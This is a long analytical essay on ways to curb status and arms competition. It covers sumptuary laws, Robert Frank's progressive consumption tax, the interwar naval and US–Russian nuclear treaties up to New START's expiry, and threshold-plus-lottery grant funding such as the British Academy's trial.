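A government that wants people to stop competing through long hours can also limit what they buy with their pay. For centuries, European governments used sumptuary laws to restrict clothes, jewellery, feasts and weddings, usually according to a person's rank. Few of these laws outlasted the eighteenth century. Robert Frank instead proposes a tax on spending, which would make displays of status more expensive without restricting what anyone may wear.

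### What the laws restricted

In 1510 England's Parliament passed an act that restricted cloth by rank. *The Tudor Sumptuary Laws* (Hooper, 1915) reports that only lords could wear cloth of gold or sable, and only knights of the Garter and their superiors could wear crimson or blue velvet. Most other men needed land worth £20 a year to wear satin in a doublet. A poor labourer whose cloth cost more than two shillings a yard faced three days in the stocks. A proclamation of 1517 limited the number of dishes at a meal, allowing nine if a cardinal was present, six for a lord and three for someone with £40 a year.

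Florence's sumptuary laws concentrated on ornament. Wilson, in *Common Threads*, cites a 1356 ban on women wearing buttons without matching buttonholes. Clothes were an obvious target because they could be very expensive. Desierto and Koyama (2024), in *The Political Economy of Status Competition*, quote a preacher who claimed that Florentine women might pay more than sixty florins for a pair of shoes. Few women spent that much, which was more than a skilled worker's annual earnings of about 37 florins.

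Most offenders paid a fine, and some lost the clothes as well. Florence fined the tailor more than the wearer, and Venice could imprison shoemakers who made platform shoes too high. In 1562 Elizabeth I ordered London to appoint four men in every ward to look for offenders, and let them keep half of what each offender forfeited. Four years later the city also posted watchmen at its gates for nine hours a day to check for silk, forbidden weapons and "monstrous" hose, the wide padded breeches then in fashion. The city court confiscated one servant's breeches and put them on public display as an example of extreme folly.

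### Ways around the laws

Sumptuary laws banned specific items, so fashion moved to whatever they left out. The early English acts dealt mainly with fabric. When men began to show off with the size of their hose, Elizabeth I limited the cloth in a pair to a yard and three quarters. London hosiers asked whether they could add a cotton lining. The city's recorder, its senior lawyer, advised against it, and they lost customers to hosiers just outside the City who were willing to sew one in. Ruffs also grew once people learned to stiffen them with starch, and Elizabeth restricted them in 1580.

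Florentines also renamed what they wore. The *Online Appendices* to Desierto and Koyama's study describe an expensive fur called *lattizi*, which historians cannot match to any animal. Women may have invented the name to evade the law. In a tale retold in *Old Florence*, a judge's notary stops a woman for wearing an embroidered border on her hood, and she unpins it and says it is a garland.

Rich offenders could treat the fine as part of the price of their clothes. Genoa's magistrates recorded more than 560 breaches between 1594 and 1598, according to the University of Cambridge (2014). Three days after they warned Salvagio de Aste, he was back in the same square in the same outfit. The historian Giulia Galastro thinks the fines were probably small compared with the cost of such clothes, which could approach the price of a sports car today.

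Some governments openly sold permission to wear luxuries. Under a Florentine law of 1373, translated in Macmillan's *Sources for Western Society*, a woman who wore gold, pearls or silk brocade owed the city 50 florins a year. The officials who drafted the law had orders to find new revenue. Such a law is a soft cap, like baseball's luxury tax.

The people responsible for enforcing the laws often had little reason to do so. London's aldermen were ready to punish apprentices but asked the government for leniency towards their fellow citizens. Outside London, most justices of the peace did very little. Informers could claim a reward, yet Hooper found only one case that informers had brought. In 1427 Florence could not find citizens willing to serve on the board that enforced its rules.

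Enforcement was stricter in some places. In Wildberg, a German community of about 1,300 people, the authorities fined 110 residents for forbidden clothing within a year in 1713–14. A study of 160 wills left by late medieval English artisans found one possible violation, a silk girdle, but few artisans may have been able to afford the forbidden cloth.

### Laws that protected rank

Frank argues for mutual limits on the assumption that all rivals accept them. Most sumptuary laws restricted only people of lower rank, and so protected the lead of those at the top. In a 1574 proclamation, reproduced by Lapham's Quarterly, Elizabeth I complained that people were wasting their inheritances on finery and falling into debt, reasoning close to Frank's. But the proclamation largely reserved purple silk and sable for the royal family, whom others were trying to imitate.

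In Desierto and Koyama's model, the ruling elite cares about the gap between its own display and that of the class below. It can widen the gap by buying more or by passing a sumptuary law. While the class below is poor, no law is needed. Once that class can afford silk but not the cost of evading a law, a law works and the elite passes one. When incomes rise further, many people can afford to break the law and enforcing it becomes expensive, so the elite does better to spend the money on finer clothes.

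The number of laws should therefore rise with income and later fall. Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 laws from across Europe between 1100 and 1850, beginning with one from Genoa in 1157. The number grew quickly in the late Middle Ages, stayed high in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and then declined. Countries with middle incomes passed the most. This evidence is only suggestive, because estimates of medieval income are rough and the pattern is less certain when each country is compared with itself over time.

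The evidence for the rise in sumptuary laws is better. Outbreaks of plague raised wages in Italian cities by making labour scarce. One outbreak in the previous two decades raised the number of laws by about 20%. The effect was strong in republics, where the gap between the elite and prosperous craftsmen was smaller, and weak or absent under despots. The data end in 1500, so they cannot be used to test the explanation for the decline.

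A few limits on dress came closer to mutual restraint. The *Online Appendices* mention Roman senators, who had reason to fear that if one of them spent lavishly, the rest would have to follow. Medieval Jewish communities often wanted their members to dress plainly, since one family's display could provoke a ruler into taxing everyone. Each household therefore had a direct interest in whether its neighbours complied.

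Treating all ranks alike did not ensure that people obeyed a sumptuary law. Genoa's late sixteenth-century rules, which Salvagio and hundreds of others broke, distinguished only between men and women, as Howie points out in *Sumptuary Laws, Gender, and Public Dressing in Early Modern Genoa*.

England dropped its sumptuary laws in 1604, a century or more before other countries, because of a dispute over royal power. A bill introduced on 24 March would have repealed the old statutes but let James I regulate dress by proclamation. The Commons rejected it by 125 votes to 75, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 1*. In June members passed a different bill, which was nominally against cloth of gold and silver, but they supported it mainly because it repealed all the earlier laws.

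Hooper concludes that members of Parliament still believed in dress codes but objected to the king making law alone. Yet later bills to revive the codes all failed. The dispute over the king's power explains when the codes were repealed better than why England then went without them. Officials had largely stopped enforcing them in the 1590s.

### A tax on what households spend

In *Luxury Fever* (1999), Frank proposed replacing the income tax with a progressive consumption tax. Each household would report its income and how much it saved that year, without having to list its purchases. It would pay tax on the difference between the two, after a standard deduction, at rates that rise with spending.

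Suppose the deduction is $30,000. The rate is 20% on the first $100,000 of taxable spending, 30% on the next $100,000 and 50% on anything above $200,000. For simplicity, the tax counts as spending.

| Household | Income | Saving | Taxable spending | Tax | Left for goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-income | $60,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Rich, saves little | $400,000 | $50,000 | $320,000 | $110,000 | $240,000 |
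| Rich, saves more | $400,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $60,000 | $190,000 |

An ordinary income tax would charge the two rich households the same, but under the consumption tax the one that saves $100,000 more pays $50,000 less. If the household that saves little wants a car costing $20,000 more, it must cut its saving by $40,000, half for the car and half for the tax. Its neighbours face similar rates, and if they all settle for the cheaper car, nobody loses standing. A household that badly wants the better car can still buy it. Frank compares this with charges on pollution, under which the firms that can cut their pollution most cheaply do so and the others pay.

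The rates rise because of what Frank calls expenditure cascades. When the richest families build bigger houses, families just below them start to find their own too small and do the same, and so on down the income scale. With two colleagues, Frank examined 181 American school districts in 2000, where the median house cost just under $125,000 on average. They measured inequality by dividing the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile by those of the median family. Where this ratio was higher by one, the median house cost about $38,000 more, even after they allowed for median income. The difference is large, but imitation may not explain all of it. A district close to a thriving city, for example, could have both more rich families and more expensive land.

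### When a tax works better than a cap

A regulator rarely knows how much people value the thing it wants to limit. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out whether a tax or a cap is better in that situation.

Suppose homeowners in a town want to build extensions that make their neighbours' houses look small. If the owners are ranked by how much they value an extension, from most to least, the Nth owner's extension is worth either 90 − N or 150 − N thousand dollars to that owner, after building costs. The town considers the two cases equally likely. It can charge $60,000 per extension, and owners will then build 30 in the first case or 90 in the second. Or it can issue 60 permits and let owners sell them to one another, so that the permits go to the owners who value them most.

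If every extension does $60,000 of harm to the neighbours, the tax makes owners account for exactly that harm, and they build the right number in both cases. The cap allows 30 too many or 30 too few. If the harm instead grows with the number built, so that the Nth extension does (2N − 60) thousand dollars of harm, the 30th is harmless and the 90th does $120,000. The best number is then 50 or 70, so the cap misses by 10 and the tax by 20.

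| Harm to neighbours | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 for every extension | 0 | $450,000 |
| Rises with each extension | $600,000 | $150,000 |

Weitzman's general formula is

advantage of the tax = σ²(c − b) / 2c²,

where σ² is the variance of the uncertain value, c is how fast the value of a further unit falls, and b is how fast its harm rises. In the example σ² is 900 and c is 1. The tax is better by 450 thousand dollars when b is 0 and worse by the same amount when b is 2.

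Status spending probably resembles the case with constant harm, since each additional big house raises the local standard by about the same small amount. A cap suits harm that increases sharply past some point, as the danger from a drug may when athletes raise the dose.

The formula assumes that the regulator knows which good to limit, but people who compete for status keep finding new ones. A tax on listed luxuries would therefore fail in the same way as a ban on listed fabrics. Frank's tax covers new goods because it applies to all spending.

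### The American luxury tax

A 1990 budget law in the United States taxed a list of luxury goods. Buyers paid 10% of the part of the price above $30,000 for a car, $100,000 for a boat, $250,000 for an aircraft and $10,000 for furs or jewellery, so a $300,000 yacht carried a tax of $20,000. After the tax began in January 1991, yacht sales fell steeply, and a study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee estimated that boat builders lost about 7,600 jobs. Congress repealed the tax in 1993 for everything except cars, and the car tax expired at the end of 2002.

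The country was also in recession when the tax began, so the tax cannot account for the whole fall. A tax on status spending is supposed to reduce that spending, so lower yacht sales alone don't show that it failed. But much of the cost fell on the people who built the yachts, while buyers could avoid the tax and still display their wealth by choosing a used boat or spending the money on a second home or a painting. Frank's tax would leave them no untaxed luxury to switch to. It would still threaten jobs in luxury trades, so a government would have to phase it in slowly enough for workers to find other work.

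### Which goods are positional?

A general tax treats all spending alike, although rank matters more for some goods than for others. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, collected surveys on this question in "Mea Culpa", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known ones. They asked people to choose between imaginary worlds, as Frank does with houses and holidays. In their 1998 survey, about half preferred earning more than others to earning twice as much but less than others. Attractiveness and intelligence were among the goods for which rank mattered most, and it mattered least for holidays. In their 2005 survey, health and safety were among the goods for which rank mattered least.

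A Swedish survey likewise found that people cared a great deal about relative income and cars but not about relative leisure or car safety. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found a less clear division in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*. Rank also mattered for holidays and insurance, and people cared about the absolute quality of their cars and houses as well as the relative quality.

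The surveys broadly support Frank's claim that people compete more over houses and cars than over leisure. They give less support to his plan to spend the revenue on public services, because in Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey people made positional choices more often for public goods than for private ones. If intelligence is among the most positional goods, parents may also compete through schooling at least as much as through houses.

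### Friedman's and Hanson's objections

The economist David Friedman, in *Following Arguments Where They Lead*, applies the argument to schooling. If a Harvard degree is valuable mainly because it helps its holder beat others to good jobs, most of the student's gain is somebody else's loss. By that reasoning, governments should tax schooling, but they subsidise it heavily. Friedman asked Frank whether he would abolish the subsidies and tax schooling instead, and reports that Frank never answered.

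Frank lists better public education among the nonpositional goods that tax revenue could buy, but his argument about houses depends on parents competing for places at better schools. The two claims are compatible if what children learn is valuable in itself, while going to a better school than the neighbours' children is a matter of rank. On that view, a government should improve all schools and tax what parents spend to get their children ahead, but it would have little reason to subsidise the most prestigious universities.

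Hanson accepts that one person's display can harm others, but he suspects that people like Frank will apply this idea only to support policies they already favour. He complained that Frank's *Luxury Fever* gives no evidence that the activities Frank wants to tax cause more wasteful rivalry than those he wants to subsidise. Surveys that Hanson later found provide some of that evidence, although answers about imaginary choices do not measure waste.

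Hanson also doubts that governments have much left to correct, because people compare themselves mainly with neighbours and colleagues, and employers, clubs and homeowners' associations can deal with much of the harm. In *Frank Folds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that Frank conceded this point in a debate with Friedman and so gave up his main reason for redistribution. In the passage Hanson quotes, Frank replies that spending by the rich harms poorer people in concrete ways, whether or not anyone feels envy. Frank adds that the rich benefit from a stable society, which depends on most people thinking its terms are fair. Hanson considers violent revolution very unlikely in the United States and sees no clear link between that risk and redistribution.

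Frank's reply about concrete harms is the more persuasive because some of them reach well beyond any club or neighbourhood. Frank's example is heavy cars. The driver of a small car is roughly five times as likely to die in a collision if the other vehicle is one of the largest sport utility vehicles, so families buy heavier cars for safety. A homeowners' association cannot control which vehicles its members meet on the road but a government could, although a tax on vehicle weight would address that danger more directly than a tax on all spending.

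## Arms limitation treaties

No authority can tax governments for building ever heavier warships the way a government can tax families for buying ever heavier cars. States that want to stop an arms race therefore have to write the limits themselves, monitor one another, and accept that any of them may leave. The most ambitious attempts were the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the nuclear treaties that the United States made with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from 1972 on. The last of the nuclear treaties expired in February 2026.

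### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger fleets of capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building capital ships and scrap specific ones, which he named. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding planned to talk patiently at first and, if the others refused, to declare a naval arms race, which the United States could afford better than any other country.

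Five countries signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these totals:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
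| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The American navy's planners had first suggested a million tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, the same ratio as the final limits but almost twice the tonnage. A fleet's value depends largely on how it compares with the fleets it might fight, so the lower limits gave each country much the same security with about half the ships.

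The treaty also limited the size and guns of individual ships. A capital ship could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches, and most aircraft carriers could weigh up to 27,000 tons. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years. Owners of surplus ships had six months to remove the guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

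The Washington treaty gave the strongest navies the most tonnage, whereas Formula One gives its leading team the least testing. Those navies therefore kept their rank and had little reason to object. Japan's admirals wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. In return, the three Pacific powers promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the American Philippines and Guam. Without nearby bases, an American fleet would be weaker when it reached Japanese waters, so the promise made up for some of the tonnage Japan had been denied.

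### From battleships to cruisers

The limit on battleships worked. Over the next ten years, the five powers started building only two capital ships, both British and both specifically allowed by the treaty. Navies scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap, and governments cut naval budgets.

Navies shifted their effort to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Before the conference, most had been building light cruisers with 6-inch guns to raid or protect merchant shipping. Afterward, they built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because these were the strongest the treaty allowed and because rivals had them. The maximum became a target, as cycling's limit on red blood cells did. *Treaty Cruisers*, an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1931), argues that the war had given European navies no reason to want these ships. They were too weakly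 protected to fight battleships and slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to catch, and 6-inch guns fired two to three times as fast as their 8-inch guns.

The new cruisers made other ships look inadequate. The article predicts larger destroyers, more heavily armed aircraft carriers and a new kind of battlecruiser to hunt the treaty cruisers. It concludes that the limit would raise naval spending across the fleet. This was one critic's forecast, and it leaves out the money saved on battleships, but it shows how a cap on one type of ship can start a race in another.

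The treaty also encouraged countries to build aircraft carriers, because it let each one convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States and Japan turned unfinished capital ships into their largest carriers, and carriers went on to matter more than battleships in the Pacific war.

### London and Japan's withdrawal

The powers tried and failed to close the gap at Geneva in 1927. Britain had bases along its trade routes and wanted many small cruisers. The United States had few bases and wanted larger ones that could travel farther, so no single limit suited both.

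The naval powers succeeded in reaching a new agreement in London in 1930, when the Depression had made savings urgent. The treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the pause in battleship building through 1936. Japan was allowed 69.75% of the American total tonnage in these smaller ships, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns. The United States agreed to build its last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would still have 72% of the American strength in that class in 1935.

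Designers then looked for new gaps in the limits. Japan built large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, just inside the limit for light cruisers, and later replaced those guns with 8-inch ones. It also put heavy weapons on torpedo boats small enough to be exempt, and in 1934 one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm.

Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty past the navy's hardliners. Weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of the wound. The hardliners gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Japan's ambassador said the country would scrap half its navy if the three powers accepted a common maximum, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. The United States and Britain refused to give up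 their lead, and in January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of the next conference.

The hardliners' grievance was the unequal ratio, but Japan had accepted it in 1922 because its navy minister thought Japan would lose an arms race. Cheating on tonnage explains less, because overweight cruisers did not change who had the stronger fleet. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons, and Japan's supposedly 8,500-ton cruisers were far heavier than their stated weight.

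The decisive change was in governments' aims. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. Dingman adds that governments in the 1920s had hoped to restore prosperity by cutting military budgets, while those of the mid-1930s found that building warships created jobs. President Franklin Roosevelt had already won approval for more than a hundred new ships to bring the American navy up to its treaty limits. After the treaties lapsed, Japan built the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old maximum.

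### Capping missiles but not warheads

The first nuclear limits left a similar gap, because they did not restrict how many warheads a missile could carry. SALT I, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement of 1972, froze the number of launchers that the United States and the Soviet Union had for long-range missiles. The Americans had 1,054 on land and the Soviets about 1,600, and the agreement set separate ceilings for submarines.

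Engineers had recently learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. The Soviet Union fitted 308 of its largest launchers with missiles that carried up to ten warheads each, 3,080 in all. The two arsenals grew as follows:

| Long-range nuclear warheads | 1972 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 5,700 | 10,563 |
| Soviet Union | about 2,500 | 10,271 |

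The cap on launchers did not cause all of this, since the United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before any agreement. But once neither side could add launchers, adding warheads was the obvious way to expand.

Putting several warheads on each missile also made the race more dangerous. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. Destroying all 100 silos would take 200 missiles with one warhead each, which is more than the attacker has, but only 20 missiles with ten warheads each. The side that struck first could then destroy the other's silos and still have 80 missiles, so each side would have more reason to strike early in a crisis.

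### Counting warheads

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Satellite photographs can show a silo but cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. SALT I relied on satellites alone, while later treaties required each side to declare its forces and admit inspectors. Under New START, the two sides exchanged data twice a year, and each could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts opened it and covered each warhead so that the inspectors could count the warheads without learning how they were made.

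Some weapons remained outside the limits. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not cover warheads in storage. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, notes that the treaty also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's exotic new ones.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

The covers dealt with a problem that, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), prevents most arms agreements. Inspectors thorough enough to prove that a country is keeping its word may also learn how to defeat it. This can keep rivals from agreeing not to race, even though an agreement could usually save them money.

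A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose a new weapon would be worth 60 to a country, and a secret programme costs 2 a year and has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10. The arms deal is worth 20 to the country, and it loses that 20 if the programme succeeds, since the weapon then becomes known, or if its rival discovers the programme first. If the chance of discovery is d, the country keeps its promise as long as

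20 × (0.2 + 0.8d) ≥ 10,

so d must be at least 37.5%.

If spies would notice a new battleship nine times in ten, the two sides need no inspectors. If spies would notice a weapon only one time in ten, the country has to let in inspectors, who also learn other things of military use. Suppose the rival would break the deal and attack if this extra knowledge were worth more than 12 to it. If inspections strict enough to deter cheating reveal knowledge worth 7.5, a deal is possible. If they reveal twice as much, worth 15, no agreement can satisfy both sides, because inspections weak enough to be safe would be too weak to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal nothing else of military use, a deal is possible however great the temptation to cheat.

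This explains why the interwar powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one even without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and a country with conscription could quickly enlarge its army, so limits on either would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspections had revealed this to France, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

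In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors who searched his palaces would have learned how he was guarded. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

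Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, which could be hidden from satellites because their launchers were mobile. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead limited inspectors to sites that the two sides had listed in advance. At one Soviet factory a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Athletes have to accept drug tests almost anywhere, but their urine samples give rivals no competitive advantage.

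Coe and Vaynman do more to explain which agreements states can make than how long those agreements last. Japan left the naval treaties even though battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922.

### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before its limits expired. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the limits beyond the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026, to allow time for talks. President Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind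 of agreement that included China.

That February Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. The six months passed without a new treaty, and in late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. By December no negotiations had started.

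No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, may deploy. Older treaties still ban nuclear weapons in orbit and nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The quickest way for either country to expand its arsenal would again be to put more warheads on existing missiles. The United States keeps one warhead on each of its 400 land-based missiles, which were designed to carry three. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, wants the nuclear powers to freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles.

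China makes it harder to agree on a new ratio. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, far fewer than the United States or Russia, but was adding to them quickly. A commission told the US Congress in 2023 that the American force planned under New START would not be enough to deter Russia and China together. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on matching the United States, both demands can be met only if China has no warheads.

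American naval planners created the same problem in 1921 when they wanted a fleet equal to the British and Japanese fleets combined for as long as those two countries were allies. Britain and Japan solved it by ending their alliance, but nobody expects Russia and China to make a similar concession.

### Did the treaties cause the cuts?

By outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile reached about 40,000 warheads in 1986, and Russia had about 4,300 in 2025. The American government has published its own figures, which include warheads in storage:

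| Year | American stockpile | Treaty limit on long-range warheads in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,255 | None |
| 1989 | 22,217 | None |
| 1994 (September) | 10,979 | None |
| 2009 (September) | 5,113 | START I |
| 2023 | 3,748 | New START |

About three quarters of the fall came before December 1994, when START I took effect and became the first treaty to cap long-range warheads. Some of the cuts were made in anticipation of the treaty, which the two presidents had signed in 1991. But many came from George H. W. Bush's decision, announced in September 1991, to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts a week later.

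Sceptics such as Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argue that better relations between states lead to fewer weapons, but that treaties do not improve relations. In her account, the United States keeps its promises while its adversaries ignore inconvenient ones and use treaties to limit the American weapons they fear most. She notes that Soviet warheads multiplied after 1972, and that after the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the two sides agreed further cuts instead of starting the arms race many had predicted. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that countries with opposed aims cannot reach meaningful agreements.

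The historical record partly supports Dodge's argument. Japan's withdrawal shows that a treaty cannot restrain a government that has decided it needs a larger force. But her first example is one-sided, because American warheads also multiplied after 1972 and the United States had been the first to deploy missiles with multiple warheads. In claiming that adversaries never reciprocated American restraint, she also overlooks Gorbachev's promises of 1991, though the United States later accused Russia of failing to keep all of them.

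Rival states can also benefit from a limit. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides have opposed interests throughout but still gain by not paying for an arms race, provided that each would notice if the other cheated. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the two superpowers, while remaining rivals, used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from New START's last years. Relations between Russia and the United States were the worst in decades, and inspections had stopped. Yet the American government judged that Russia had stayed close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, perhaps slightly exceeding it at times in 2024. Russia was also fighting a costly war in Ukraine and may not have wanted more warheads. Even if so, the treaty let each side plan for the force its rival actually had instead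 of the largest it might have been building.

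## Qualifying thresholds followed by a lottery

Countries in an arms race have to watch each other because more weapons always bring some advantage. If a contest has an organiser, such as a research funder or a university, the organiser can set a standard and hold a lottery in which everyone who meets it has the same chance, so effort beyond the standard brings no advantage.

### Why effort stops at the threshold

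Suppose four equally able researchers apply for one grant, which is worth 40 days of work to each of them. Three of them spend five days on their applications. The fourth researcher's expected gain, in days, is then as follows:

| Days the fourth researcher works | Best application wins | Draw among all who worked at least five days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 34 | 4 |

Suppose four equally able researchers compete for a grant worth 40 days of work, and an application takes five days to qualify. If the best application wins, a researcher who works a sixth day while the others stop at five turns a one-in-four chance into a certainty, so the others respond by working longer too. In this all-pay contest, the four spend an average of 40 days between them, the entire value of the grant. If a lottery picks the winner from the qualifying applications, a sixth day gains nothing,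 so all four stop at five. They spend 20 days between them, and each expects a net gain worth five days.

The draw also removes a limited-ambition agent's disadvantage. Once it qualifies, it has the same chance as a rival that keeps polishing, and it uses fewer resources. But its standard for "good enough" must be at least as high as the organiser's. The organiser must also make that standard clear, because applicants who have to guess it may work extra days to be safe.

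### What ranking wastes in science funding

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which staff at leading American universities spent 19% of their research time on grant proposals. In their model, each scientist has a project whose value the funder cannot see. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so proposals help the funder find them, but they have no other value to the funder. Writing a proposal may sharpen the idea, which in their main example makes up for a third of the research lost to writing it.

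If reviewers make no mistakes and the funder supports 15% of projects, the scientists with the best 15% all write equally strong proposals, just strong enough that nobody with a weaker project finds it worth competing. When grants become scarcer, the best of the excluded projects is more valuable, so it takes more work to keep its owner out. Gross and Bergstrom's example has projects worth between 0.25 and 1, with weak ones more common. With error-free reviewers, the model gives these averages per grant:

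| Rule | Value of the funded project | Research lost to writing proposals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Fund the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Fund the top 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Draw among the top 45%, fund a third of them | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Compared with funding the top 15%, the lottery supports projects worth 0.14 less on average but reduces lost research by 0.25. The net gain per grant stays at 0.28 however few of the qualifying projects the funder supports, because scientists put proportionally less work into qualifying when their chance of winning is smaller.

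Scientists also want grants for prestige and promotion, which do nothing for science. If prestige and promotion are worth 0.25 per grant, the value of the research lost when the funder picks the top 15% rises to 0.85, more than the funded projects are worth. The lottery still produces a net gain of 0.09.

These values are illustrative, not estimates from data. Real reviewers make mistakes. When grants are scarce, these mistakes reduce the waste, because extra polish improves a proposal's chances less if reviewers cannot tell the best proposals apart. A funder can also sort proposals into a few tiers and give the higher tiers better odds. In the model, this compromise wastes less than ranking and selects better projects than a single draw.

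Simpler application forms do not solve the problem. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its main application, but researchers spent more time on it. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two competitions a year with one two-stage competition in 2012, but applicants' total workload hardly fell. Gross and Bergstrom point out that neither reform changed the value or number of grants, which determine effort in their model.

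### The British Academy's trial

New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation were among the first funders to use partial lotteries. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, adopted one in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Assessors decide whether each application is good enough, judging the proposal, the applicant's record, the method, the timetable and the costs. Every application that passes enters a draw.

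About 60% of applicants pass the qualifying threshold, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, the Academy received over 1,200 applications and funded 19% of them. If the usual share passed, each qualifying applicant had slightly less than a one-in-three chance of being funded.

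After the British Academy introduced the draw, applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100 by early 2025. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes and found that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. Gross and Bergstrom's model leaves out this effect. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, researchers save time overall only if each application takes at least 45% less work. The Academy expects some saving because an application that only has to pass does not need repeated editing, but this expectation is based on applicants' incentives rather than on measurements of their time.

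The share of applications from researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so their share of awards grew mainly because they made up more of the applications, rather than because their odds improved.

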